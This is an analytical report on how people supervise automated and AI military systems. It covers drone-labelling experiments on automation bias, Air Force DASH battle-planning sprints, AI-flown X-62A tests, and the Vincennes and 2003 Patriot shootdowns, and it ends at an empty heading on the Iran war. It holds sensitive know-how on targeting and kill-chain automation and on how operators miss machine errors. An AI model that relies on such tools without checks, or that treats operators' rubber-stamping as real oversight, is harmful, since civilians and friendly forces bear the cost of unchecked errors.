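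A more recent experiment shows how this happens on a screen. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 volunteers each supervised four simulated drones that were looking for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The volunteers' average age was 24, and more than half had never used a drone. They flew a five-minute mission at each of four levels of autonomy. In every mission the drones missed two targets, and at the three higher levels they also mislabeled two targets.

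| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the drones do | Find objects | Also suggest a label | Also select the label, but wait for approval | Label objects by themselves |
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Unsafe routes chosen (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

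Consent and veto had about the same overall score. But people corrected the fewest wrong labels under veto, and they found fewer of the missed targets than when they labelled everything themselves. The overall score barely reflects this because the drones were right about 92% of the time, so a person who stopped checking would lose few points. As most participants believed, veto mode gave them more time to watch the drones and catch errors, but they caught fewer.

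In advice mode, the drones suggested a label for every target, but this made almost no difference to workload, stress or accuracy. Participants complained that they still had to examine each picture and select the label. Consent mode required the same judgement, but the drone had already filled in the answer. This mode was faster and more comfortable because agreeing was the easiest response, which also makes it easy to agree with a mistake.

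These results support requiring approval for labels when there is time. They are weaker evidence about the base's ten-second veto, because the drones here acted first and people could correct them only afterward. Each person also saw only two wrong labels per mission, and the counts of unsafe routes are too small to rank the modes. Rebensky and colleagues dropped six people whose trust ratings were far from average or who took their own pictures unusually often or rarely, which may have removed some of the most or least watchful participants.

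### Why mistakes get past people

Operators miss mistakes partly because of where they look. In veto mode, the drones' labels went straight into a list of solved items, which operators didn't have to open. A wrong label in that list looked just like a correct one. Targets the drones miss are even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the list to reject and the operator has to be watching the camera at the right moment.

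Operators can miss the machine's mistakes when their workload is too high or too low. Horowitz and Kahn found that people relied on advice more in the harder rounds, when they had less time or could see less of the aircraft. But participants in the drone experiment had the lowest workload when they corrected the fewest wrong labels. Cutting the workload can give overloaded operators time to check the machine's work, but it isn't enough by itself, because operators with little to do may stop checking.

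A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that the pressure to find more targets grows the longer a conflict goes on, because forces work through their original list in about two weeks. For example, an operator who carefully checked 20 targets a day in the first week might have to approve 100 a day in the fourth. A test run at the first week's pace wouldn't show how well the operator catches mistakes at the faster one. Defense One also found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users.

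People are also less watchful when a machine has a good record. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. They quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that agrees with the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh on constant and varying reliability. Another reading is that the bias comes from constant reliability, because people who occasionally see a machine make errors are reminded to check it.

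People can trust a machine even without a record of good performance. Holbrook's participants had no evidence that the robot was any good, yet those who considered it more intelligent deferred to it more often. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the online experiment, a talking humanoid changed people's minds in 68% of disagreements, compared with 65% for a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box.

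Operators can also pick up the machine's mistakes. In three experiments, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped. In the third experiment, the errors didn't decrease at all once people worked alone. They also spread to ambiguous cases, as if people had learned a new rule from the machine. This is a problem for any plan that relies on operators taking over when the software fails. It also complicates tests that compare the same people with and without an aid, because those who use the aid first may repeat its mistakes in the unaided session.

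Fear of blame may also discourage commanders from overruling the AI. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* argues that a commander who trusts their own judgement and is wrong may look negligent, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured effect. People can also be more reluctant to agree with the AI when agreeing would mean killing someone. The Israeli personnel were most averse to the AI when the expected collateral damage was high, and Holbrook's participants were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one. Nobody in these experiments risked a court martial or their career, so the results can't show how strong either pressure is in service.

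### Which remedies help?

Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. Deciding first forces people to look at the evidence. Holbrook's own participants all committed to an answer first, but most still gave way when the robot disagreed. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so committing may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough for people who had no evidence to go back to. At the base, deciding first would also use up seconds that the operator doesn't have.

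Explanations have more reliably made people accept advice than helped them judge it. In the Israeli experiments, explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which people complied twice as often when they could see why a planning program recommended re-routing a drone. More compliance is good if the recommendation is right, but a convincing reason to follow a wrong one does harm.

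The effect of an explanation probably depends on what it contains. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Suppose the base's software labels an object hostile and lists two reasons: it's flying low and sending no identification signal. Both would also be true of a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder. The reasons only make the label seem better founded, but a camera picture and a list of friendly flights would let the operator find the mistake.

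General warnings about uncertainty have little effect on untrained people. Most people deferred to the robot despite its warning that it could be wrong. In the nine-country study, describing the AI as extensively tested made people less than two percentage points more likely to change their answers. The cadets responded more strongly to the same description, so warnings may work better on people who have learned what testing means.

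A confidence figure for each item could be more useful, and Rebensky and colleagues suggest trying one so that people know which labels to review. But operators might then check the high-confidence labels even less than they do now. For example, a helicopter that the software labels a drone with 94% confidence would get less scrutiny.

The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age, but they were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, so training may not explain the difference. Their results also don't show that training makes people better at accepting correct advice. If the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI could do harm by moving people who know nothing about it to the level of knowledge at which they rely on it most.

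An academy could test this fairly cheaply. It could give a randomly chosen half of a class several sessions with software that makes realistic mistakes, and tell them after each session what they had missed and what they had wrongly rejected. The other half would spend the same time on ordinary recognition practice. Several weeks later, both halves would face new mistakes at a realistic rate. The delay matters because a habit of checking that fades within a month won't be much use to a crew on a six-month deployment.

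## What have trials with military crews found?

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has repeatedly brought serving crews and software developers together in Las Vegas for two weeks at a time to test whether AI can help crews plan battles. It calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The software has been far faster than the crews, and in the third sprint the best tool also produced a much larger share of workable plans. The Air Force has published much less about how well crews plan when they use the software.

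Most of the participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from consoles. They put together plans with many parts, any of which may be wrong, whereas the cadets in the aircraft-identification experiment judged one silhouette at a time.

### How a sprint works

The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 separate decisions, and each sprint in 2025 focused on one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how a sprint works. Crews first fight a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home bases, while the developers watch. The developers then write software, and the crews try it in further simulations and report what's wrong with it. Finally, the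 crews fight a similar battle with the finished tools.

The crews always work without AI first. This suits the developers, some of whom arrive not knowing what each crew member does, but it makes the AI's effect harder to measure. By the final run, the crews have had up to two weeks' practice with this kind of problem, and some of any improvement may come from that. The organisers can't give half the crews the software first, because nobody has written it yet. But they could bring in a fresh crew at the end and have it solve half the problems without AI.

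Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, of the squadron that hosts the sprints, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, while his squadron goes in expecting to discover something. Holding such an experiment to the standards of an operational test would be a little unfair. But a colonel on the team that leads the sprints said that the second sprint "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical", and that claim should be held to those standards.

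### The first two sprints

In April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked with developers from four companies and an in-house Air Force team. The software had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable against something on the battlefield, which could mean striking it, rescuing it or resupplying it. With the tools, the crews' average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been, as Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports. (Deb Henley is an Air Force public affairs writer, and most of the published results come from her articles.)

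The seven-fold gain in speed is a result for people and software together, which is rare in this series. The error figure covers only the machine, whose errors were on a par with human ones, according to the officer then leading the project. Judging the speed gain requires the error rate of crews who had the tools, because a crew that accepted every suggestion without reading it would also decide very quickly.

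The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. This is hard because a single strike may need one weapon on one aircraft, another on a second aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop. Six companies and the in-house team wrote software that ranked the options, and tested it with crews in 45-minute simulations.

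Estimates of how much faster the software was range from 16 to about 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads the sprints, said it was 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. By total time, that makes the software about 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used the same figures to calculate that it was about 400 times faster per plan.

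The figures of 120 and 400 don't include the time a person needs to check the plans. If checking takes a minute per plan, a crew that checks all ten needs a little over ten minutes in total, so it finishes only about 1.6 times faster than a crew without AI. A crew that checks only the top-ranked plan finishes about 14 times faster, but it relies on the software's ranking.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody can read 100 solutions a minute, so a crew depends on the first few on the list being good. A validity rate averaged over all 6,000 doesn't measure that.

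Some of the plans had errors that were easy to miss. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that sent an infrared-guided weapon against a target in cloudy weather. To notice the problem, a battle manager would have to know how the weapon finds its target and also consider the weather. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to check that the plans were viable.

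Ohlund's account sounds more positive but is compatible with the other one. He said the software's error rate was similar to that of people, who also produce bad plans. He also said a single fix would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. That may well be true, but developers who find a fix by studying their failures need to test it on new problems to show that it works.

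Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the sprint's final demonstrations compared crews with and without AI on speed, quantity and quality. Researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork. The comparison that matters most therefore seems to have been made, but the figures the Air Force released from it describe the software.

### 97% against 48%

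In the third sprint, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, intelligence and jamming to support it. They typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

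Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97% figure is for one tool, whose developers had put all the briefing data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The software's time doesn't include that human work. In a war, the data would change every hour and somebody would have to keep preparing it.

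Picking the best of several tools also inflates the result. Seven teams took part. If seven tools were each 80% reliable and each faced 20 problems, the best would score about 91% on average through luck alone. The best tool would therefore probably score somewhat lower next time, though luck can't plausibly explain a gap between 48% and 97%. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

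The crews also had several disadvantages. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and they had an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, full of statistics on missiles and jammers. Under pressure they forgot or misremembered some of it, while the software had the same documents without this problem.

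The Air Force wants a network that connects all the services, so it needs to know how crews cope with problems they don't normally handle. The organisers put crews under stress because, as Ohlund put it, operators in a real battle aren't just sitting there waiting for a problem to solve. They used unclassified stand-ins for real data because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months. The unclassified setting also let six companies and two allies take part.

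Some crew members thought the unfamiliar problems were a fair reflection of their job. After the second sprint, a staff sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors, and that he would need them in a future war. The 48% may therefore be a reasonable estimate of how today's crews would do with such problems, though it's a poor estimate of how they do in their own field. The problems ranged from ordinary airstrikes to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, so the Air Force could presumably split the 48% by type of problem and show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

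Software helps most where the crew knows least, but there the crew is also least able to tell a good plan from a bad one. Crews that produce invalid plans half the time because they don't know what a jammer can do may not notice when the software makes the same mistake. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, prefers to keep the uses of AI narrow at first because operators then still have a fairly good intuition for what the results should look like, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The third sprint took a broader approach.

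### The missing comparison

The Air Force's public accounts of the 2025 sprints provide most of the information for the first two columns below but little for the third, which is needed to support a claim about teaming.

| Sprint | Crews alone | AI alone | Crews with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Baseline run, no figures given | Three times as many valid solutions as the crews, with similar errors | Decisions seven times faster, no error rate given |
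| July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, with errors similar to the crews' | One airman's report that a ten-minute task became much faster |
| September 2025 | 48% of plans valid, in about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, in under a minute | No figures given |

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the sprints, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. They may, but a crew would have hardly any room to improve on the best tool in the third sprint, because spoiling more than about 3% of its good plans would lower the score.

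The score leaves out some of what a crew contributes. Two plans can both be valid even if only one suits the commander's goal or leaves enough fuel for the next mission. People might be very good at choosing between them. A trial could measure this by having commanders rate the plans that crews chose, without knowing which crews had used AI.

The same centre ran a related experiment in June 2025 that came closer to showing what each side adds. Targeting crews made their own plans, and observers compared them with an AI application's recommendations for the same situations. Henley (2025) writes in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* that the differences brought out human strengths such as intuition and experience, but gives no counts. Counts would help show whether crews and software could do better together. If each solves 70 problems out of 100, choosing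 between their answers can't help when both fail on the same 30, but when they fail on different problems, a team that always knew which answer to trust would solve all 100.

### Why did the errors disappear?

In July the software's plans had subtle errors, and two months later the best tool's plans were 97% valid. The technology may have improved, since many of the companies came back for the third sprint and had learned what battle managers need. But Claude was describing the tools in general, while the 97% figure is for the best one, working with carefully prepared data.

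The weather probably matters too. The squadron's commander traced some of the earlier inaccurate decisions to weather data that the Air Force hadn't given the software. People would have considered the weather automatically. In the third sprint the simulation still didn't fully include it, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed or that a flight was late. Software can handle a closed airfield without knowing that clouds block an infrared seeker. The kind of mistake that Claude described may therefore have been less likely to occur, or to be counted as a mistake.

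In July the software made about as many errors as people did, and in September the best tool made far fewer. The crews' results also differed, so part of that change could come from crews doing worse on unfamiliar problems. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. The Air Force could separate them fairly cheaply by running the September tools on the July problems, with the weather included, and giving each tool both the raw and the prepared data.

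Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs) in the third sprint. Grounding the software in a fixed set of human-checked documents is a well-known way to prevent hallucinations. It doesn't prevent the cloud mistake, in which the plan omits a relevant fact but states nothing false.

### The 2026 events

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger event called MASH, for Multi-DASH. One tool suggested what to do about a target, a second company's tool matched weapons to the task, and a third produced the full plan. Space Force members served in the crews for the first time.

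Chaining tools can compound their errors. If three linked tools are each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody catches, the final plan is right about 91% of the time. At 90% each, it is right about 73% of the time. A crew that sees only the finished plan may also struggle to trace a mistake to the first step, so a trial of linked tools should record where each error began and whether anyone could see it.

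The most concrete result so far is one captain's account in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six with the tool. The difference is probably too big for a week's practice to explain fully. Still, this is one team's experience, and he didn't say how many of the five or six plans were good. Frost's laboratory saw a marked rise in the volume and quality of plans during the second week, but Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way, and described only "initial trends".

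In another sprint, in July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the battle (U.S. Space Force, 8 September 2026). Changing the rules was a good addition because software that has learned one set of rules may keep recommending targets that the new rules forbid, and the crew has to notice. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, with ambiguous problems that had no perfect answer.

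Such problems are more realistic and much harder to score. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or quality, although Frost said the data supported the operators' conclusions. Software also showed crews and developers measurements from each run in real time.

### Pilots in aircraft that AI flies

A pilot in an AI-controlled aircraft may not have the extra minute that a battle manager can usually take to check a doubtful plan. The main American test aircraft of this kind is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test software in flight. In 2023 it flew close-range dogfights against a piloted F-16 in a DARPA programme, as El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* recounts. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never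 needed to during the dogfights.

This is encouraging evidence about the AI's flying but weaker evidence about supervision, because a safety pilot's only job is to watch the aircraft and take over if it does something dangerous. In combat, the same person might be directing several drones and talking on the radio. Safety pilots are also watching for collisions and broken safety limits, so they may have no reason to intervene when the AI flies safely but uses poor tactics.

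DARPA tried to measure how pilots divide their attention when an AI directs the aircraft and they have other work. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted an L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded the physical responses of a pilot in the back seat, who was working on a battle-management task. They compared the time the pilot spent on that task with the time spent looking outside to check on the aircraft. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, which made the experiment safer but still let the pilot in the back feel as if the AI were flying.

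Flying in a real jet exposes pilots to turning forces that no desktop simulator can reproduce. But a pilot who stops looking outside may trust the AI or may just be busy. To tell whether pilots' trust matched how well the AI flew, the researchers would also need runs in which it flew badly.

People can react very differently to AI in the cockpit. In DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the tool off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, The War Zone reports. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was far more trusting. In May 2024 he rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it chased a piloted jet at more than 550 miles an hour, according to Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. He said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight is very little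 evidence that the AI can be trusted with that decision, since flying well in a dogfight is a different skill from deciding what to shoot.

In April 2026, the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The AI found its target with a real infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. Even if the AI made no other attempts and the 27 were independent, its true failure rate could still be about 10%. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor and helped develop the AI, also says that handing over such tasks frees pilots to concentrate on tactics, which is plausible but can't be measured by counting intercepts.

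The Test Pilot School also tested stronger safety rules that month, which stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its users have set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such rules could reduce the safety pilot's workload. They also create something new to test with people, because when an aircraft suddenly breaks off an attack to stay inside a limit, its pilot may think it has malfunctioned.

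The Air Force had begun piloted flights and autonomy tests on a group of modified F-16s by July 2026, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). More pilots should soon be able to judge the autonomy for themselves.

### What short trials catch and miss

Testing a tool with a real crew for two weeks is an efficient way to find out that it doesn't fit the job. In the second sprint, some tools failed to recognise a particular type of message, and the developers struggled to combine data from different sources. Such faults can ruin software in service, but the companies found them while they could still change the code. Crews learned from the trials too. The staff sergeant who worried about his training said he would normally have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate a contact, but the software led him to consider a satellite,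 which puts no crew at risk.

Large gains in speed also show up quickly. Although the Air Force's accounts don't give the number of operators in any of the sprints, even a few crews would be enough to notice a task shrinking from an hour to ten minutes.

A trial can miss rare failures. If the organisers of the third sprint had checked 300 plans and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still have been 1%. At that rate, a tool that generates 6,000 solutions an hour would produce 60 hallucinations an hour. Most would be too far down the list for anyone to see, but the organisers would need to check many more top-ranked plans to know how often a hallucination reaches a commander.

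A fortnight is also too short to show how long use of the tools affects a crew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools, which gave her "about 80% solutions" to build on. After six months of mostly good plans, she might finish the last 20% less carefully, and a newer colleague who had never planned without the software might not know how to finish it. Developers also sat right behind the crews during the sprints, ready to explain odd results. To test the effects of long use, the Air Force would have to bring the same crews back after half a year, without the developers, and plant some errors.

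The enemy in these trials has mostly been part of the scenario. Schultz described the second sprint as a generic contest of red against blue, and the T-38 in the April flights served as a target to intercept. A real opponent would study the software. If it learned that the tool ranks weapons by their chance of destroying a target, for instance, it could put out cheap decoys that look valuable, and the software might recommend using the best missiles on them. The crew might notice the trick, but only if it questioned a plan that had passed every validity test. The Air Force could test this by giving the opposing team its own copy of the software a week before the battle.

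## What have real operations shown about the human role?

In the best-documented failures, someone could have held fire but had about a minute at most to decide and believed something false about the object on the screen. Two of these cases led to published official reports. In 1988, the crew of an American warship misread largely correct data and shot down an airliner. In 2003, American missile crews relied on software that had mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles. The systems in both cases followed rules that engineers had written, so the cases are better evidence about how people supervise machines than about the errors of today's AI. Officials have said much less about how people supervised AI in the 2026 war with Iran.

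### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, displays them and controls weapons. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the system's sensor data were accurate and showed the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to.

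The rules let Captain Will Rogers fire on an aircraft that showed hostile intent without waiting for it to shoot first. He told his superior that he meant to fire on one approaching aircraft when it came within 20 nautical miles, and the superior agreed but told him to warn it first. The aircraft didn't answer. Rogers still held fire at 20 miles because his ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft that would confirm a threat.

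Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes when he decided to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also directing the gun battle, with one gun out of action and the ship turning hard at 30 knots.

His crew gave him two pieces of false information. An operator briefly saw an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield and it didn't follow the airliner automatically. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but it remained labeled as an F-14.

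Another operator later reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although that operator's console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the report on without looking at his own console, which also had the right altitude. Rogers was watching the large shared screens, which couldn't show altitude in real time.

This was almost the reverse of automation bias, because the computer was right and the officers believed a colleague instead. Training them to check a colleague's report against the computer might have helped, but training them to be more sceptical of the computer wouldn't have.

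The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored the warnings. The investigators couldn't repeat the encounter with a correct report, but testers could do so in a simulator by giving some crews the false report and others the true one, then counting how many in each group fired.

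The cause of the operator's error is also disputed. The investigation's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject data that don't fit. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes later research that attributes the error to too much information and unwieldy displays. Scenario fulfilment calls mainly for changes in training, while the problems identified in the later research call mainly for a redesigned display.

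Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, told Ding that he had argued for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. His managers had some fair objections, including that the display lacked space and that the radar might not measure the trend well. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for one. Without the indicator, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and work out the trend in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.

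Tests before the shooting were too easy to expose the problem. Three weeks after the shooting, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, published a report that drew on interviews from before it. They found that Aegis test crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the next threat. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell an attack was about to start when aircraft left the immediate test area. The auditors also complained that operational tests lacked this kind of stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*.

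The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. This shows that a crew could read the data, though the other ship's crew might not have done so in the middle of the Vincennes's gun battle.

A warship crew made this kind of mistake again 36 years later. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Navy investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports.

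### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar to detect and classify aircraft and missiles, then fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, and operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

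During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery without hurting anyone.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew signalled the jet to identify itself, got no reply, and launched. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

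The software already treated silence as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's check counted the same evidence twice. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its pilot and navigator probably couldn't see. A simpler identification signal might have helped, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

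The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Another review, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), gives less than ten seconds. The two may have measured from different points, but neither explains the difference. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and hadn't taught them to recognise false alarms. American investigators found that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

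The second shooting resulted partly from a precaution that commanders took after the loss of the Tornado. They wanted each target checked again before a launcher fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. Hawley writes that radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a Navy F/A-18 instead.

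The official finding was slightly different: operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In both accounts, several people believed in a missile that didn't exist. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight.

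If Hawley is right, the director was deciding whether to fire under the standby arrangement, but thought the decision was whether to prepare. The US Air Force's chief scientist later warned that people lose track of which mode a system is in, and here the confusion extended across two levels of command.

The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) reports that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that had learned to trust the system would have had no reason to expect nearly a third of its alarms to be wrong.

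The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's main actions. Hawley is more pessimistic because people are poor at watching for long periods and then stepping in at short notice. He writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He still accepts automation because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. He wants crews to practise difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the machine.

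In 2003, the Air Force's immediate, cruder remedy was to stop Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but removed much of Patriot's usefulness, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request authorisation. Luckily, no more missiles came, and the crews launched no more interceptors in that campaign.

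### What earlier tests had shown

The Army already knew about some of Patriot's faults. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, and the identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises. Hawley found that software upgrades hadn't fully fixed the classification problem and that crews hadn't learned about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

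Testers couldn't have relied on finding these failures by chance. There were two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as an independent trial, testers would need about 61,000 sorties in a row without a wrong shot to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. But they knew about the faults, so they could have reproduced them in a test. Twenty crews would have been enough to show whether most would fire at a friendly jet with a failed transponder.

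| Shooting | What the machine provided | What people did | What testers could have staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | The correct altitude, but no sign of whether it was rising or falling | Believed a colleague's wrong report | A climbing airliner during a gun battle |
| Tornado, 2003 | A wrong label | Made a check that repeated the software's own evidence, then fired | A friendly jet that descends and sends no identification |
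| F/A-18, 2003 (Hawley's account) | A false missile track | Ordered launchers to ready without meaning to fire | A false track while launchers are on standby in automatic mode |

These tests are easy to design now that the accidents have happened, but before 2003 testers might reasonably have chosen other cases. The standby arrangement didn't exist until the war had begun, so only a quick trial in the field could have caught its flaw.

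Even when a machine works as its developers expect, they can be wrong about how crews will use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot's software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, Ding reports, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long. A battery that had been running continuously failed to stop an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Someone who had watched a crew work for a few days might have noticed that the crew never switched the computer off.

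Problems found in a test can also go unaddressed. In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software meant partly to fix the faults from 2003. Hawley's team saw that the soldiers weren't learning what they needed in training before the test. During the test, crews again shot at simulated friendly aircraft, and many of the same human problems returned. The request to release the software still described the system as fine and mostly ignored those results. According to Hawley, Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance, which made it easier to set aside.

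### AI in the war with Iran

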